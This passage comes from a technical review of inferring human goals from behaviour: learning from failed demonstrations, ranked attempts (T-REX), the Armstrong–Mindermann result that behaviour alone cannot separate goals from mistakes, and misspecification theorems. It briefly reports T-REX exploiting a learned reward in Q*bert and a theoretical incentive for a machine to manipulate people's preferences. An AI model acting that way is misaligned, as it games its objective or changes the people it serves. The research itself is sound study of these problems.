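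The researchers also pointed out that repeating similar movements many times is ambiguous, because the person may think they are close to success or may have shown that nothing in that area works. They suggested that someone could tell the robot whether each new attempt was better or worse than the last. Failed demonstrations can still be useful when there are many variables. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard taught a robot to play ping pong from failed attempts, and it learned faster than with a random strategy.

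### Comparing failures with successes

The donut method learns a movement, while the method in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) learns a goal, in the form of a reward function, from both successful and failed demonstrations. Someone has to label each demonstration as a success or a failure and list the features that might matter, such as how much water a robot spills when it pours. The reward is a weighted sum of these features.

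*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the objective, which is to maximise

H + Σ wₖzₖ − (λ/2) Σ wₖ²

while keeping the robot's average for each feature equal to the average in the successful demonstrations. Each term has a different job:

- H is the *causal entropy* of the robot's policy, a measure of how varied its actions are. Maximising it stops the robot from adopting habits that the demonstrations do not call for.
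- zₖ is the robot's average for feature k minus the average in the failures, and wₖ is a weight. Their product rewards the robot for differing from the failures.
- The last term stops the weights from growing without limit. The constant λ sets how strongly it does this.

For a given policy, the best weight is wₖ = zₖ/λ. Suppose the failed attempts spilled an average of 60 millilitres and the robot currently spills 20, so z is −40. If λ is 40, the robot loses one point for each millilitre it spills. If λ is 10, it loses four. The algorithm starts with a large λ and gradually reduces it, so it first learns from the successes and then relies more on the failures.

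Failures are most useful in situations that the successes do not cover. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that compares the robot's behavior with the failures, starting from the states where those failures began. If the successes had begun in the same states, a robot that matched them exactly would differ from the failures by a fixed amount, so the failures would add nothing.

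Shiarlis and colleagues tested their method on simulated and real-robot data. It learned faster and generalised better than the same kind of inverse reinforcement learning without failures, especially when there were few successful demonstrations. They also note that people may find it easier to fail on purpose than to succeed. The method treats a staged spill and an accidental one alike because both are labelled as failures, so it does not have to work out what the person was trying to do.

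### Learning from a ranking

A person may be unable to provide any successful demonstrations but still know which of two attempts was better. Brown and colleagues use such comparisons in *Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation*, or T-REX. The input is a set of recorded attempts, ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward, and R is the total for an attempt. The network treats the probability that attempt j is better than attempt i as

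exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

If two attempts have total rewards of 3 and 1, the probability given to the first being better is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct order. In this example, that penalty is 0.13 if the first attempt was better and 2.13 if it was worse. The robot then practises to earn as much of the learned reward as it can.

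A robot that learns a reward function from ranked failures can outperform the best demonstration. Suppose three attempts to pour water spill 80, 50 and 20 millilitres, and are ranked from worst to best in that order. A reward function that subtracts points for spilled water fits this ranking. It also gives a higher score to a pour that spills nothing, although nobody has demonstrated one.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. The demonstrators were programs at different stages of training, so most played badly. The researchers ranked 12 attempts for each game by score. T-REX saw the screen with the score and number of lives hidden. The table compares its average scores with those of the demonstrations and a behavioural cloning method.

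| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Behavioural cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 15 | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 40 | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −16 | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

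T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero, while behavioural cloning never matched the average demonstration. But a high score does not prove that T-REX inferred the goal. In Q*bert, its learned reward was a poor guide to the real score, and T-REX did well because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, it learned to reward long, close games.

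The Pong result points to a general weakness of rankings. If the people who spilled less water also poured more slowly, a reward for slowness would explain the ranking as well as a reward for not spilling, and a robot rewarded for slowness might hardly pour at all. More attempts help only if some distinguish between the two explanations, such as a slow attempt that spills a lot.

The ranking does not have to be perfect. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX still worked with up to about 15 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order. When online workers compared the Atari recordings, they ordered 63 to 88 per cent of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrators in five of the eight games. When it learned from correctly ranked recordings of human novices, it beat the best player in three of five games.

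### What the robot has to be told

| Method | Attempts | What someone must tell the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grollman and Billard | Failures only | That they failed, and when the robot has succeeded | A movement that works |
| Shiarlis and colleagues | Successes and failures | Which are which, and what features might matter | A reward function and a policy |
| Brown and colleagues | Attempts of varying quality | Which attempts were better | A reward function to practise with |

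A ranking contains more information than a label. If all 12 attempts failed, labeling them failures does not distinguish between them, but ranking them gives 66 pairwise comparisons. None of these methods needs a description of the task, but whoever supplies the labels has to know the task. The online workers, for example, read a short description of each game's goal before comparing the recordings.

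An observer who isn't told which attempts failed, like the toddlers in Meltzoff's experiment, has to work that out. Some robot learning methods can pick out bad demonstrations without labels, but according to Brown and colleagues, they need most of the demonstrations to be good. If nine people out of ten grip a jug too low and drop it, the one successful demonstration will look like the exception.

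The order of the attempts can sometimes replace a label. When Brown and colleagues ranked attempts at simulated movement tasks by when the learner made them, T-REX did about as well on most tasks as it did with the true ranking. Like searching near a person's last attempt, this assumes that later attempts are better. That assumption would mislead the robot if the person was getting tired or had just started trying a new approach.

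### When only part of the attempt was bad

A person demonstrating a task may lift a glass and carry it across the room correctly, then drop it at the table. A robot that learns only that the attempt failed may avoid the steps that went well as well as the mistake.

Each method offers some protection. Shiarlis and colleagues' method gives no negative weight to a feature that is as common in the robot's behaviour as in the failures, so it need not penalise lifting the glass. T-REX trains on short clips ranked by the attempt they come from, so a good reach in a bad attempt gets the wrong label. Similar reaches in better attempts can offset the error. Grollman and Billard look for disagreement between attempts, which works if people vary the part they are getting wrong. If someone always lets go too early but reaches for the glass from a different side each time, the robot will copy the mistake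 and change the reach.

The person can also say which part of a demonstration was bad. MacGlashan, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let people label single steps as well as whole attempts. In a small test, an agent takes eight steps across a grid to a pink square but crosses a blue square that it should avoid. The person marks that step as bad and the whole attempt as good. From this one labeled demonstration, the agent learns to reach the pink square while avoiding the blue ones.

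In the model, the more an attempt's good steps outnumber its bad ones, the more likely the whole attempt is to be labelled good. With the settings in the example, an attempt with seven good steps and one bad one has a 99.8 per cent chance of getting a good label. That suits the grid but not the dropped glass, where one bad step ruins the attempt. Given only the label "failed", the model would give a high probability that several steps were bad.

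Pan and colleagues divide the task into stages in advance. For a car learning to park, a person marks the positions it has to pass through, and the car tries each stage separately. The person then demonstrates only the stages where it struggles. In simulated route-planning tasks, this method needed only a fraction of the demonstrations that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needed.

### Failure data in current robots

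Many current robots use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The instruction specifies the task, so failed attempts mainly help the robot learn how to do it. Much recent work also uses failures by robots rather than people, and the researchers already know what task the robot was meant to do.

Successful demonstrations still dominate robot training data, according to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). Developers often discard failures or give them only a rough label. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) argues that models trained only on successes cannot recognise or correct their own failures. *RESample* (2025) tries to address this by finding situations where a trained robot is likely to go wrong and adding examples of recovery to the successful demonstrations.

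Other recent methods develop the older ideas. *Failing Forward* (2026) trains two action generators, one on successes and one on failures, and uses the second to steer the robot away from movements likely to fail. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) looks for failed demonstrations worth including in imitation training. It also describes π*0.6, a system that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and expert corrections. Before retraining, the system uses reports of success or failure to estimate how promising a situation is.

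Attempts that are only partly bad remain a problem. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* describes a single label of success or failure as too crude, since a robot may fail by misjudging where an object is, planning badly, squeezing too hard or letting the object slip. The survey recommends recording when the failure began, what caused it and whether the robot recovered. It also cites work that extracts the useful segments of failed attempts.

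A robot can learn something from unlabeled failures. *WorldLine* (2026) trains a simulator that predicts what a robot's cameras will see after each action. The training data include missed grasps, collisions and dropped objects, none labeled as failures. The simulator can still learn that a loosely held cup will fall, because that doesn't depend on whether anyone meant to drop it.

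## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

The methods described so far all relied on information or assumptions beyond the behaviour itself. Reddy and colleagues gave people known goals, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumed a particular way of planning, and the people who taught robots said which attempts had failed. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that without such help, an observer cannot infer what a person wants, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

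### Any behaviour fits any goal

In their model, a planner is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner covers everything between wanting something and acting, including false beliefs, habits and haste. A person is a pair (p, R), which is *compatible* with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π for every reward function. Observing π therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

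Other planners cause the same problem as that one, which ignores what the person wants and so may look like a trick. Suppose the man at the door pushes it when he finds it shut, pulls it if pushing fails, and walks through whenever it is open. The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions to him. The last column shows what a machine would do to help him if it treated each explanation as true.

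| Planner | What he wants | How he chooses what to do | How a machine would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | To get through | Tries to open the door, but pushes first out of habit | Open the door |
| Reversed | To stay out | Does what the limited planner would do to get through | Lock the door |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Makes these movements whatever he wants | Nothing it does matters to him |
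| Greedy | To make exactly these movements | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Leave him to it |

The limited planner is the ordinary interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann reverse it by defining −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). If the man wants to stay out, his reward function is −R, and −p(−R) = p(R). The two reversals cancel, so he behaves as before. The greedy planner's reward function gives one point for each action in π and nothing for any other action.

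In the first calculation for the door, seeing the man pull after a failed push raised the probability that he wanted to get through to about 99 per cent. This result depended on the only man on the list who wanted the door shut also being good at keeping it shut. A man with a reversed planner wants to stay out but would still pull, obey a sign saying "pull", and walk through if someone held the door open. If the observer asked him, he would say he wanted to get in, because his policy also determines his answers.

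All four explanations imply the same policy, so they predict the same behaviour in every situation, including those that never arise. Observing more behaviour therefore cannot change their relative odds from those in the prior.

A small example shows the same thing. Suppose the door may or may not have a sign, and the man can push or pull in either case, which gives four possible policies. He wants either to get in or to stay out. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each goal, so there are 16 possible planners. Whichever policy the observer sees, 4 of the 16 planners produce it if he wants to get in, and 4 produce it if he wants to stay out. If all 16 are equally likely whatever he wants, his behaviour is no evidence of which goal he has.

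Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but this is harmless because the order of preference doesn't change either. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen the person act optimally in enough different environments. That doesn't help separate goals from mistakes, because the observer doesn't know whether the person acts optimally.

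The ambiguity can also lead a machine to choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as it possibly could. Suppose a machine can open the door or lock it, and the right choice is worth one point. If it tosses a coin, it loses half a point on average whatever the man wants, and if it favours one choice, it loses more than that on average when he wants the other. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers thought this part added little to the earlier work and advised emphasising the paper's results on simplicity.

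### Whether simplicity helps

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. One might expect it to favour a man who pushes out of habit over a man who plans backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They then show how to build the strange pairs cheaply:

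1. Take the simplest pair compatible with the person's policy, whatever it is.
2. Add an instruction to apply its planner to its reward function, which produces the policy.
3. Add an instruction to wrap the policy up as an indifferent planner with no goal, or as a reward function for a greedy planner.

The added instructions are short, and they stay the same length however complicated the person is. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the instructions take 200, the indifferent and greedy pairs take at most 1,000,200. Reversal is easier still, because a program needs only two minus signs to turn any pair (p, R) into (−p, −R).

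These proofs alone do not defeat Occam's razor. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so an explanation that is 200 bits longer starts out about 10⁶⁰ times less likely. If the sensible pair happened to be the simplest, the prior could still favour it over the indifferent and greedy pairs by a huge margin. Its advantage over the reversed pair would be much smaller. If the minus signs add three bits, the odds are only 8 to 1, and which pair they favour depends on convention, because a programming language built around minimisation might describe the reversed planner more briefly.

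The case against the razor therefore also depends on the sensible pair being more complex than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and argue for this informally, pointing out how detailed human error is. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair has to reproduce such differences.

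They also point out that people disagree about what counts as an error. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

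Any program that produces the behaviour must be long because the behaviour itself is detailed, so the sensible pair could still be the shortest despite its detail. The pairs' disagreements about errors are better evidence that the sensible pair is more complex. It implies how far a person fell short of the best action in every situation, whereas the indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the person never fell short. The sensible pair therefore contains a long record of errors that the others lack, which makes it more complex unless a short program could work out that record from the behaviour alone. Nobody has found such a program, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

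The NeurIPS reviewer who wanted more about simplicity also asked for a better defence of this assumption than the submitted version gave, and raised the paper's score after the authors explained it. The same reviewer worried that the constants in the proofs could be large.

The results also depend on the programming language. A language could use the single character 0 for the sensible pair and require millions of characters for every other pair. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their proofs to "reasonable" languages, in which the added instructions are short, and acknowledge that how to define "reasonable" is a long-standing open question. Someone could build a typical person's goals into the language so that the sensible pair came out shortest, but this would only move the missing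 assumption into the language.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising programs that take a long time to run would count against the greedy planner, which looks slow because it has to check the policy once for every available action, but not against the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs that use either planner, but would still allow a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

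### The game Kasparov won

Stuart Russell has questioned how much the result matters in practice. When Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he could in principle have been trying to lose and won by mistake. Russell argues that it would be ridiculous to think so.

Armstrong agrees about Kasparov but still thinks the result matters. When he played chess with his young daughter, he sometimes tried to lose, to encourage her, without making it obvious. Sometimes he won anyway, because she didn't see the opportunity he had left her. Kasparov wants to win when playing in public for $700,000, but he might not if he were playing a young daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. To use this context, an observer has to know that people value real money far more than Monopoly money, and nothing about the printed paper itself shows this.

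Russell's example of Kasparov playing Deep Blue is a good reason not to let the theorem undermine ordinary judgements. A chess player can resign at any time, so anyone who thinks Kasparov wanted to lose has to explain why he was able to beat Deep Blue but unable to resign. However, this argument assumes that someone so good at winning would also be able to lose. An observer could not infer this assumption about Kasparov's planner from his moves.

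Armstrong's example supports a weaker point than the theorem does. A father who lets his daughter win has an ordinary goal and plans sensibly, so an observer could learn what he is doing by watching him play other adults, whereas no amount of watching would expose a reversed planner. The example does show that an observer needs to know both how well people plan and what they care about in different settings.

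Inverse reinforcement learning can work well when its assumptions are close enough to the truth. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The same trips are compatible with travellers who want to arrive late and consistently choose routes that work against that goal, but a developer can safely ignore that possibility.

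### What an observer could assume

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premise a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what people want or what counts as a mistake that observation alone cannot supply. They compare the problem to the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody can work out what ought to be from what is without a further premise. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share many such assumptions. The researchers hope a few weak assumptions would be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data.

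We can judge a proposed assumption by which explanations of the man at the door it excludes. Assuming he is Boltzmann-rational rules out a reversed or an indifferent planner. But the example of the closed shortcut showed that this assumption is too strong. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a compromise that starts with a Boltzmann-rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends assuming *resource rationality*, meaning that people make good use of their limited time, memory and attention. The man may push the door out of habit because habits take less thought. The paper suggests that this assumption, unlike simplicity, may let us identify what people want. It rules out the reversed planner, which puts its limited effort into getting what the man does not want, but not the greedy planner, which needs hardly any thought and gets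 the highest possible reward.

The paper describes a similar problem with utility functions that give a score of one to exactly what the person did. It proposes treating a utility function as less plausible if it is too hard to maximise, but this doesn't rule out the explanation that a man values his own habits, because he can maximise that reward effortlessly. An observer would also have to assume something about goals, such as that people usually care more about results than about particular movements. This assumption won't always hold, since a child with new scissors may just want to cut, and infants copied a toy mouse's hops when there was no house for it to reach.

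Armstrong and Mindermann are more sceptical of resource rationality. They consider a version in which people's biases would have been the best use of limited thought in some ancestral environment. That version assumes that people's goals roughly match evolution's, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is certainly false.

Another possibility is to assume that people improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning how to get what they want. In one version, the learner has *no regret*, which means that their average loss relative to the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks towards zero. In the other, the learner gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational. The researchers prove guarantees for some methods of learning the person's preferences, and prove that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

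If the man pushes the door for a week and pulls it from then on, this assumption makes his later behaviour the better guide to his goal. It also counts against the reversed planner, who would want to stay out and be getting worse at it. A man who wants nothing is harder to rule out under the no-regret version, because he has no regret whatever he does.

An observer could also learn the link between behaviour and goals from examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on behaviour paired with known reward functions, and the behaviour can be suboptimal in any way. But someone still has to supply the reward functions, and the model will be reliable only for people who make the kinds of mistakes found in the examples.

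Looking inside the person's mind might help too, but only if the observer knows what its parts represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, a hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think he probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he does. If her decision procedure multiplies card probabilities and calls when she is likely to win, she is evidently after the money. But to see this, the observer has to know which part of her brain represents the chance of winning.

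Normative assumptions also affect what counts as manipulation. Suppose a machine shows people a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product. The advertisement may have made them want it, or may have led them to act against what they want. Both explanations fit their behaviour before and after the advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that gives even a small probability to the first explanation may act to change people if the changed people would be much easier to satisfy.

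### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also questions whether a reward function is the right thing to look for. It argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons as choices arise, and that sometimes their values do not settle the choice. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may have no preference between the two and yet not consider them equally good. A reward function cannot represent this, because it must either score one option higher or score them the same. So even an observer who had found the right planner could be looking for a reward function that does not exist.

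The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A robot receptionist, for instance, would need to know only whether the man at the door is trying to come in and whether it should let him, not everything he values. This problem is much smaller, but it still requires inferring goals, since the receptionist has to tell a visitor who is pushing the wrong way from a caretaker checking the lock. The role helps by making some of the assumptions explicit, such as that people who come to a reception desk usually want to enter.

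### What behaviour reveals about beliefs

Two papers from 2025 examine what behaviour reveals about an agent's *world model*, another term for internal model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can be given any goal from a large set. They prove that if the agent does well enough on goals with several steps, an observer can work out the dynamics of its environment from its choices alone.

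Their method gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose a robot must commit at the start to getting a sticky door to open either on at least 30 of its next 50 pushes or on fewer than 30. Its choice shows which it considers more likely, and varying the number 30 narrows down how often it expects a push to work.

If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

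√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle 51-step goals reveals P to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one must handle 101-step goals to reveal P as precisely. An agent that pursues only immediate results reveals nothing about these probabilities, even if it always makes the best choice. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction.

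This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because Richens and colleagues know the agent's goals. A policy that accepts any goal is, in effect, a planner, and the observer can test it directly. With a person, the observer can only give instructions and assume that the person adopts them, as Reddy and colleagues did with their training tasks. Economists also rely on known goals. Rawat and Rust explain that choices alone do not identify rewards, beliefs and discounting together. They add that researchers can still infer tennis players' beliefs from their serves, because the players' goals are clear.

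The theorem shows how to recover a model of how the world works, rather than of what the agent thinks, and this is possible only because the agent is competent. Someone who keeps pushing a door that needs pulling may not be competent enough. Richens and colleagues therefore describe a variant that assumes the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model. The same method then recovers the agent's model, even if it is wrong.

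Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict an agent in a new setting. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works. It is then used on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The table gives the chance of a good outcome under two world models that fit everything the observer has seen.

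| | Original patients | New patients, first world model | New patients, second world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment B for the new patients, and one with the second would choose A. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has, and can infer only that the AI expects B's success rate to be between 40 percentage points below A's and 80 points above it. More observation can help here, unlike with the reversed planner, because the two models give different predictions for situations the observer has not yet seen. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, the AI's past behaviour does not rule out either treatment.

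These limits assume that the observer can measure what the AI is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI whose own idea of health differs from the measured one. If the two ideas agree at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient measures as healthy, the range widens to between 64 points below and 82 above. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two ideas are related, the range runs from 100 points below to 100 above, so the observer can learn nothing from the AI's behaviour about what it will choose.

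## What happens when the model of human error is wrong

In practice, an observer assumes something about how people make mistakes, and the assumption is usually at least slightly wrong. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans examined how this affects inverse reinforcement learning. Their most detailed example is Alice, who puts off writing a paper.

### Nine days to write a paper

Alice has nine days. On any day she can do the work, which loses her 1 point because it is tedious, or relax, which loses her nothing. If she does the work, she later gets a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day she waited. The observer knows everything except R. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

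A perfectly rational person would never do this. If R is worth the work, she should start on the first day, because waiting only shrinks the reward. If it isn't, she should never start.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. One assumes that she chooses the best action apart from random noise, and infers the amount of noise along with R. After six days of relaxing, this model assigns a very high probability to the paper not being worth the work to her. When she writes it on the last day, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and after nine days of observations its estimate of R returns almost to its starting value.

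The other model allows for hyperbolic discounting, which Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman also used to explain the detour to the doughnut shop. If k is 1, work that takes away 1 point today seems to take away only half a point if done tomorrow. Provided the reward arrives on the same date either way, Alice will plan every morning to start the next day, until the last day. This model never assigns a high probability to her not caring. An assistant using the model without hyperbolic discounting might have offered, on day six, to take the paper off her calendar.

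A wrong model of human error can still predict behaviour well. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. A model with the right goal and a small error about how the person pursues it could easily score lower. The difference becomes obvious only when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, for example, the first model still predicts another day of the boring task.

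The observer can also be wrong about what the person knows or is able to do. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords may appear to want to reset them. If the observer thinks an impossible action was possible, the person will seem to have avoided it on purpose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan in which wrong assumptions about the available options were sometimes catastrophic.

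### Which errors do no harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which departures from an assumed model leave the inferred reward usable. They assume the observer has unlimited data and chooses a reward function that would produce the person's behaviour if the assumed model were correct.

They judge the result by two standards. The lenient one requires the inferred and true reward functions to have the same best policies, while the strict one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the conditions for three common models. In the last model, maximum causal entropy, the person gives up some reward for more varied actions.

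| What the observer assumes | Best policies are right if the person | Whole order is right if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Fits the model exactly | No guarantee, even then |
| Boltzmann rationality | Takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | Is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Fits the same model, with any weight on variety |

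Suppose someone at a drinks machine chooses coffee 60 per cent of the time, water 30 per cent and tea 10 per cent. She likes coffee best and prefers tea to water, but the water button is next to the coffee button and she often presses it by mistake when she wants coffee. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly infer that coffee is her favourite but wrongly infer that she prefers water to tea. The error does no harm while coffee is available, but if it runs out, an observer choosing for her would pick water instead of tea.

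The woman who took five steps towards a closed shortcut fails even the lenient standard, since the step she took most often was not the best one. A wrong β, on the other hand, is harmless here. If the observer assumes a β of 1 and it is really 2, all the inferred rewards come out twice as large, which doesn't change their order. (With little data β still matters, because it determines how quickly the observer becomes confident.)

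### A small error about the future

The observer also has to assume a discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count, and the environment's dynamics, which determine how actions change its state. Skalse and Abate proved that if either assumption is wrong, none of these models can guarantee the correct optimal policies. They supposed at the time that a nearly correct assumption would give a nearly correct answer, but left the question for later.

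Skalse and Abate's later result, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), is less reassuring. They score the difference between two reward functions from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Unrelated reward functions score about 0.5. If the observer's assumed discount rate or dynamics are even slightly wrong, the difference between the inferred and real reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

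To see why, suppose a person gains 90 points for entering a room and loses 100 points for leaving it on the next step. If the person values a reward on the next step at 90 per cent of its present value, the gain and the loss cancel out. Losing 10 points for each extra step inside keeps this true however long the person stays. The room therefore has no effect on that person's behaviour, and would still have none if the amounts were a million times larger.

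Suppose the person's real figure is 91 per cent, but the observer assumes 90. The observer could infer a reward function that includes the enormous version of the room, because it makes no difference under the assumed figure. But at 91 per cent, a visit subtracts a million points, so a machine that planned with this reward function and the correct figure would go to great lengths to avoid a harmless room. A small error about the dynamics has a similar effect. A bet that wins or loses the same amount on a fair coin doesn't affect a person's choices, whatever the stake, but if the coin is slightly biased, a large bet matters a lot.

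In a third result, Skalse and Abate proved that if a model's predictions change smoothly with the rewards, as in the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can almost completely reverse the inferred order of preferences. With a β of 1, someone who values turning left 0.01 points more than turning right turns left 50.25 per cent of the time. Someone with the opposite preference does so 49.75 per cent of the time, so an observer whose estimate is off by half a percentage point can mistake one for the other. This matters little if the person barely cares which way to turn, but someone who cares a great deal and is very erratic would behave the same way.

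These are all worst cases. An observer who favours simple reward functions has little reason to invent the room, and Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their results. For instance, if the person wants only to make one particular move, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are best. So inferring a single goal may be safer than inferring everything a person values, provided the observer is right that there is only one goal.

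### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward function by one or more numbers, such as the position of a landing pad, and measure the observer's error as the squared distance between the inferred and true numbers. They also assume that the data would identify a single reward function if the observer's model of the person were correct.

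They measure the error in that model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of a person's action to the probability the model gave it. It is zero when the model is right. If someone turns left 80 per cent of the time and the model predicts 60 per cent, the divergence is about 0.09.

They begin with a negative theorem for settings where actions vary continuously. For any model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, and for whom each observed action was the most likely one. The observer's estimate of that person's reward would still have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

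In their example, the action is a number between 0 and 1, like the setting of a dial. The person wants the dial near 0 but hugely overvalues a thin sliver of settings around 1. If the sliver is thin enough, the person might choose a setting in it only once in 1,000 tries, so the standard model describes them almost perfectly. But each setting within the sliver is more likely than any setting outside it. If an observer sees only one choice and it falls in the sliver, they will conclude that the person wants the dial at 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person has to be biased towards exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

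Their positive theorem rules out such people by requiring *strong log-concavity*. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward number, the line must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. An action can become more likely and then less likely as the reward number rises, but not the other way round. If this holds for both the real person and the observer's model, then

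average squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

with the divergence averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so improving the model of the person should pay off.

The limit may be too loose to be useful. When a Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 1 chooses between two options, and the unknown number is the difference in their value, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of them. If p is 0.99 for some possible reward, c is at most 0.0099 and the multiplier is at least 202. The condition can also fail for ordinary behaviour. In a small grid described by Hong and colleagues, going up is the best move when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

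Skalse and Abate object that nobody knows how often the condition holds. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, since rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but imply opposite preferences. The two groups' theorems do not contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues assume from the start that only one reward function fits, which excludes the wide range of others that could fit without that assumption.

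Their experiments suggest that small errors in the model of a person often cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. They simulated people who underestimated danger or were too impatient, in grids where a person could settle for a nearby reward of 1 or take a dangerous route to a better one. The error in the inferred value of the better reward grew gradually with the error in the model.

They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. Like the players in the study by Reddy and colleagues, these people misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Its estimates improved as the researchers shifted its model from near-perfect play towards the imitation. This result is encouraging, but the observer had only one number to infer, and it learned from the imitation program's behaviour rather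 than directly from the players.

### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

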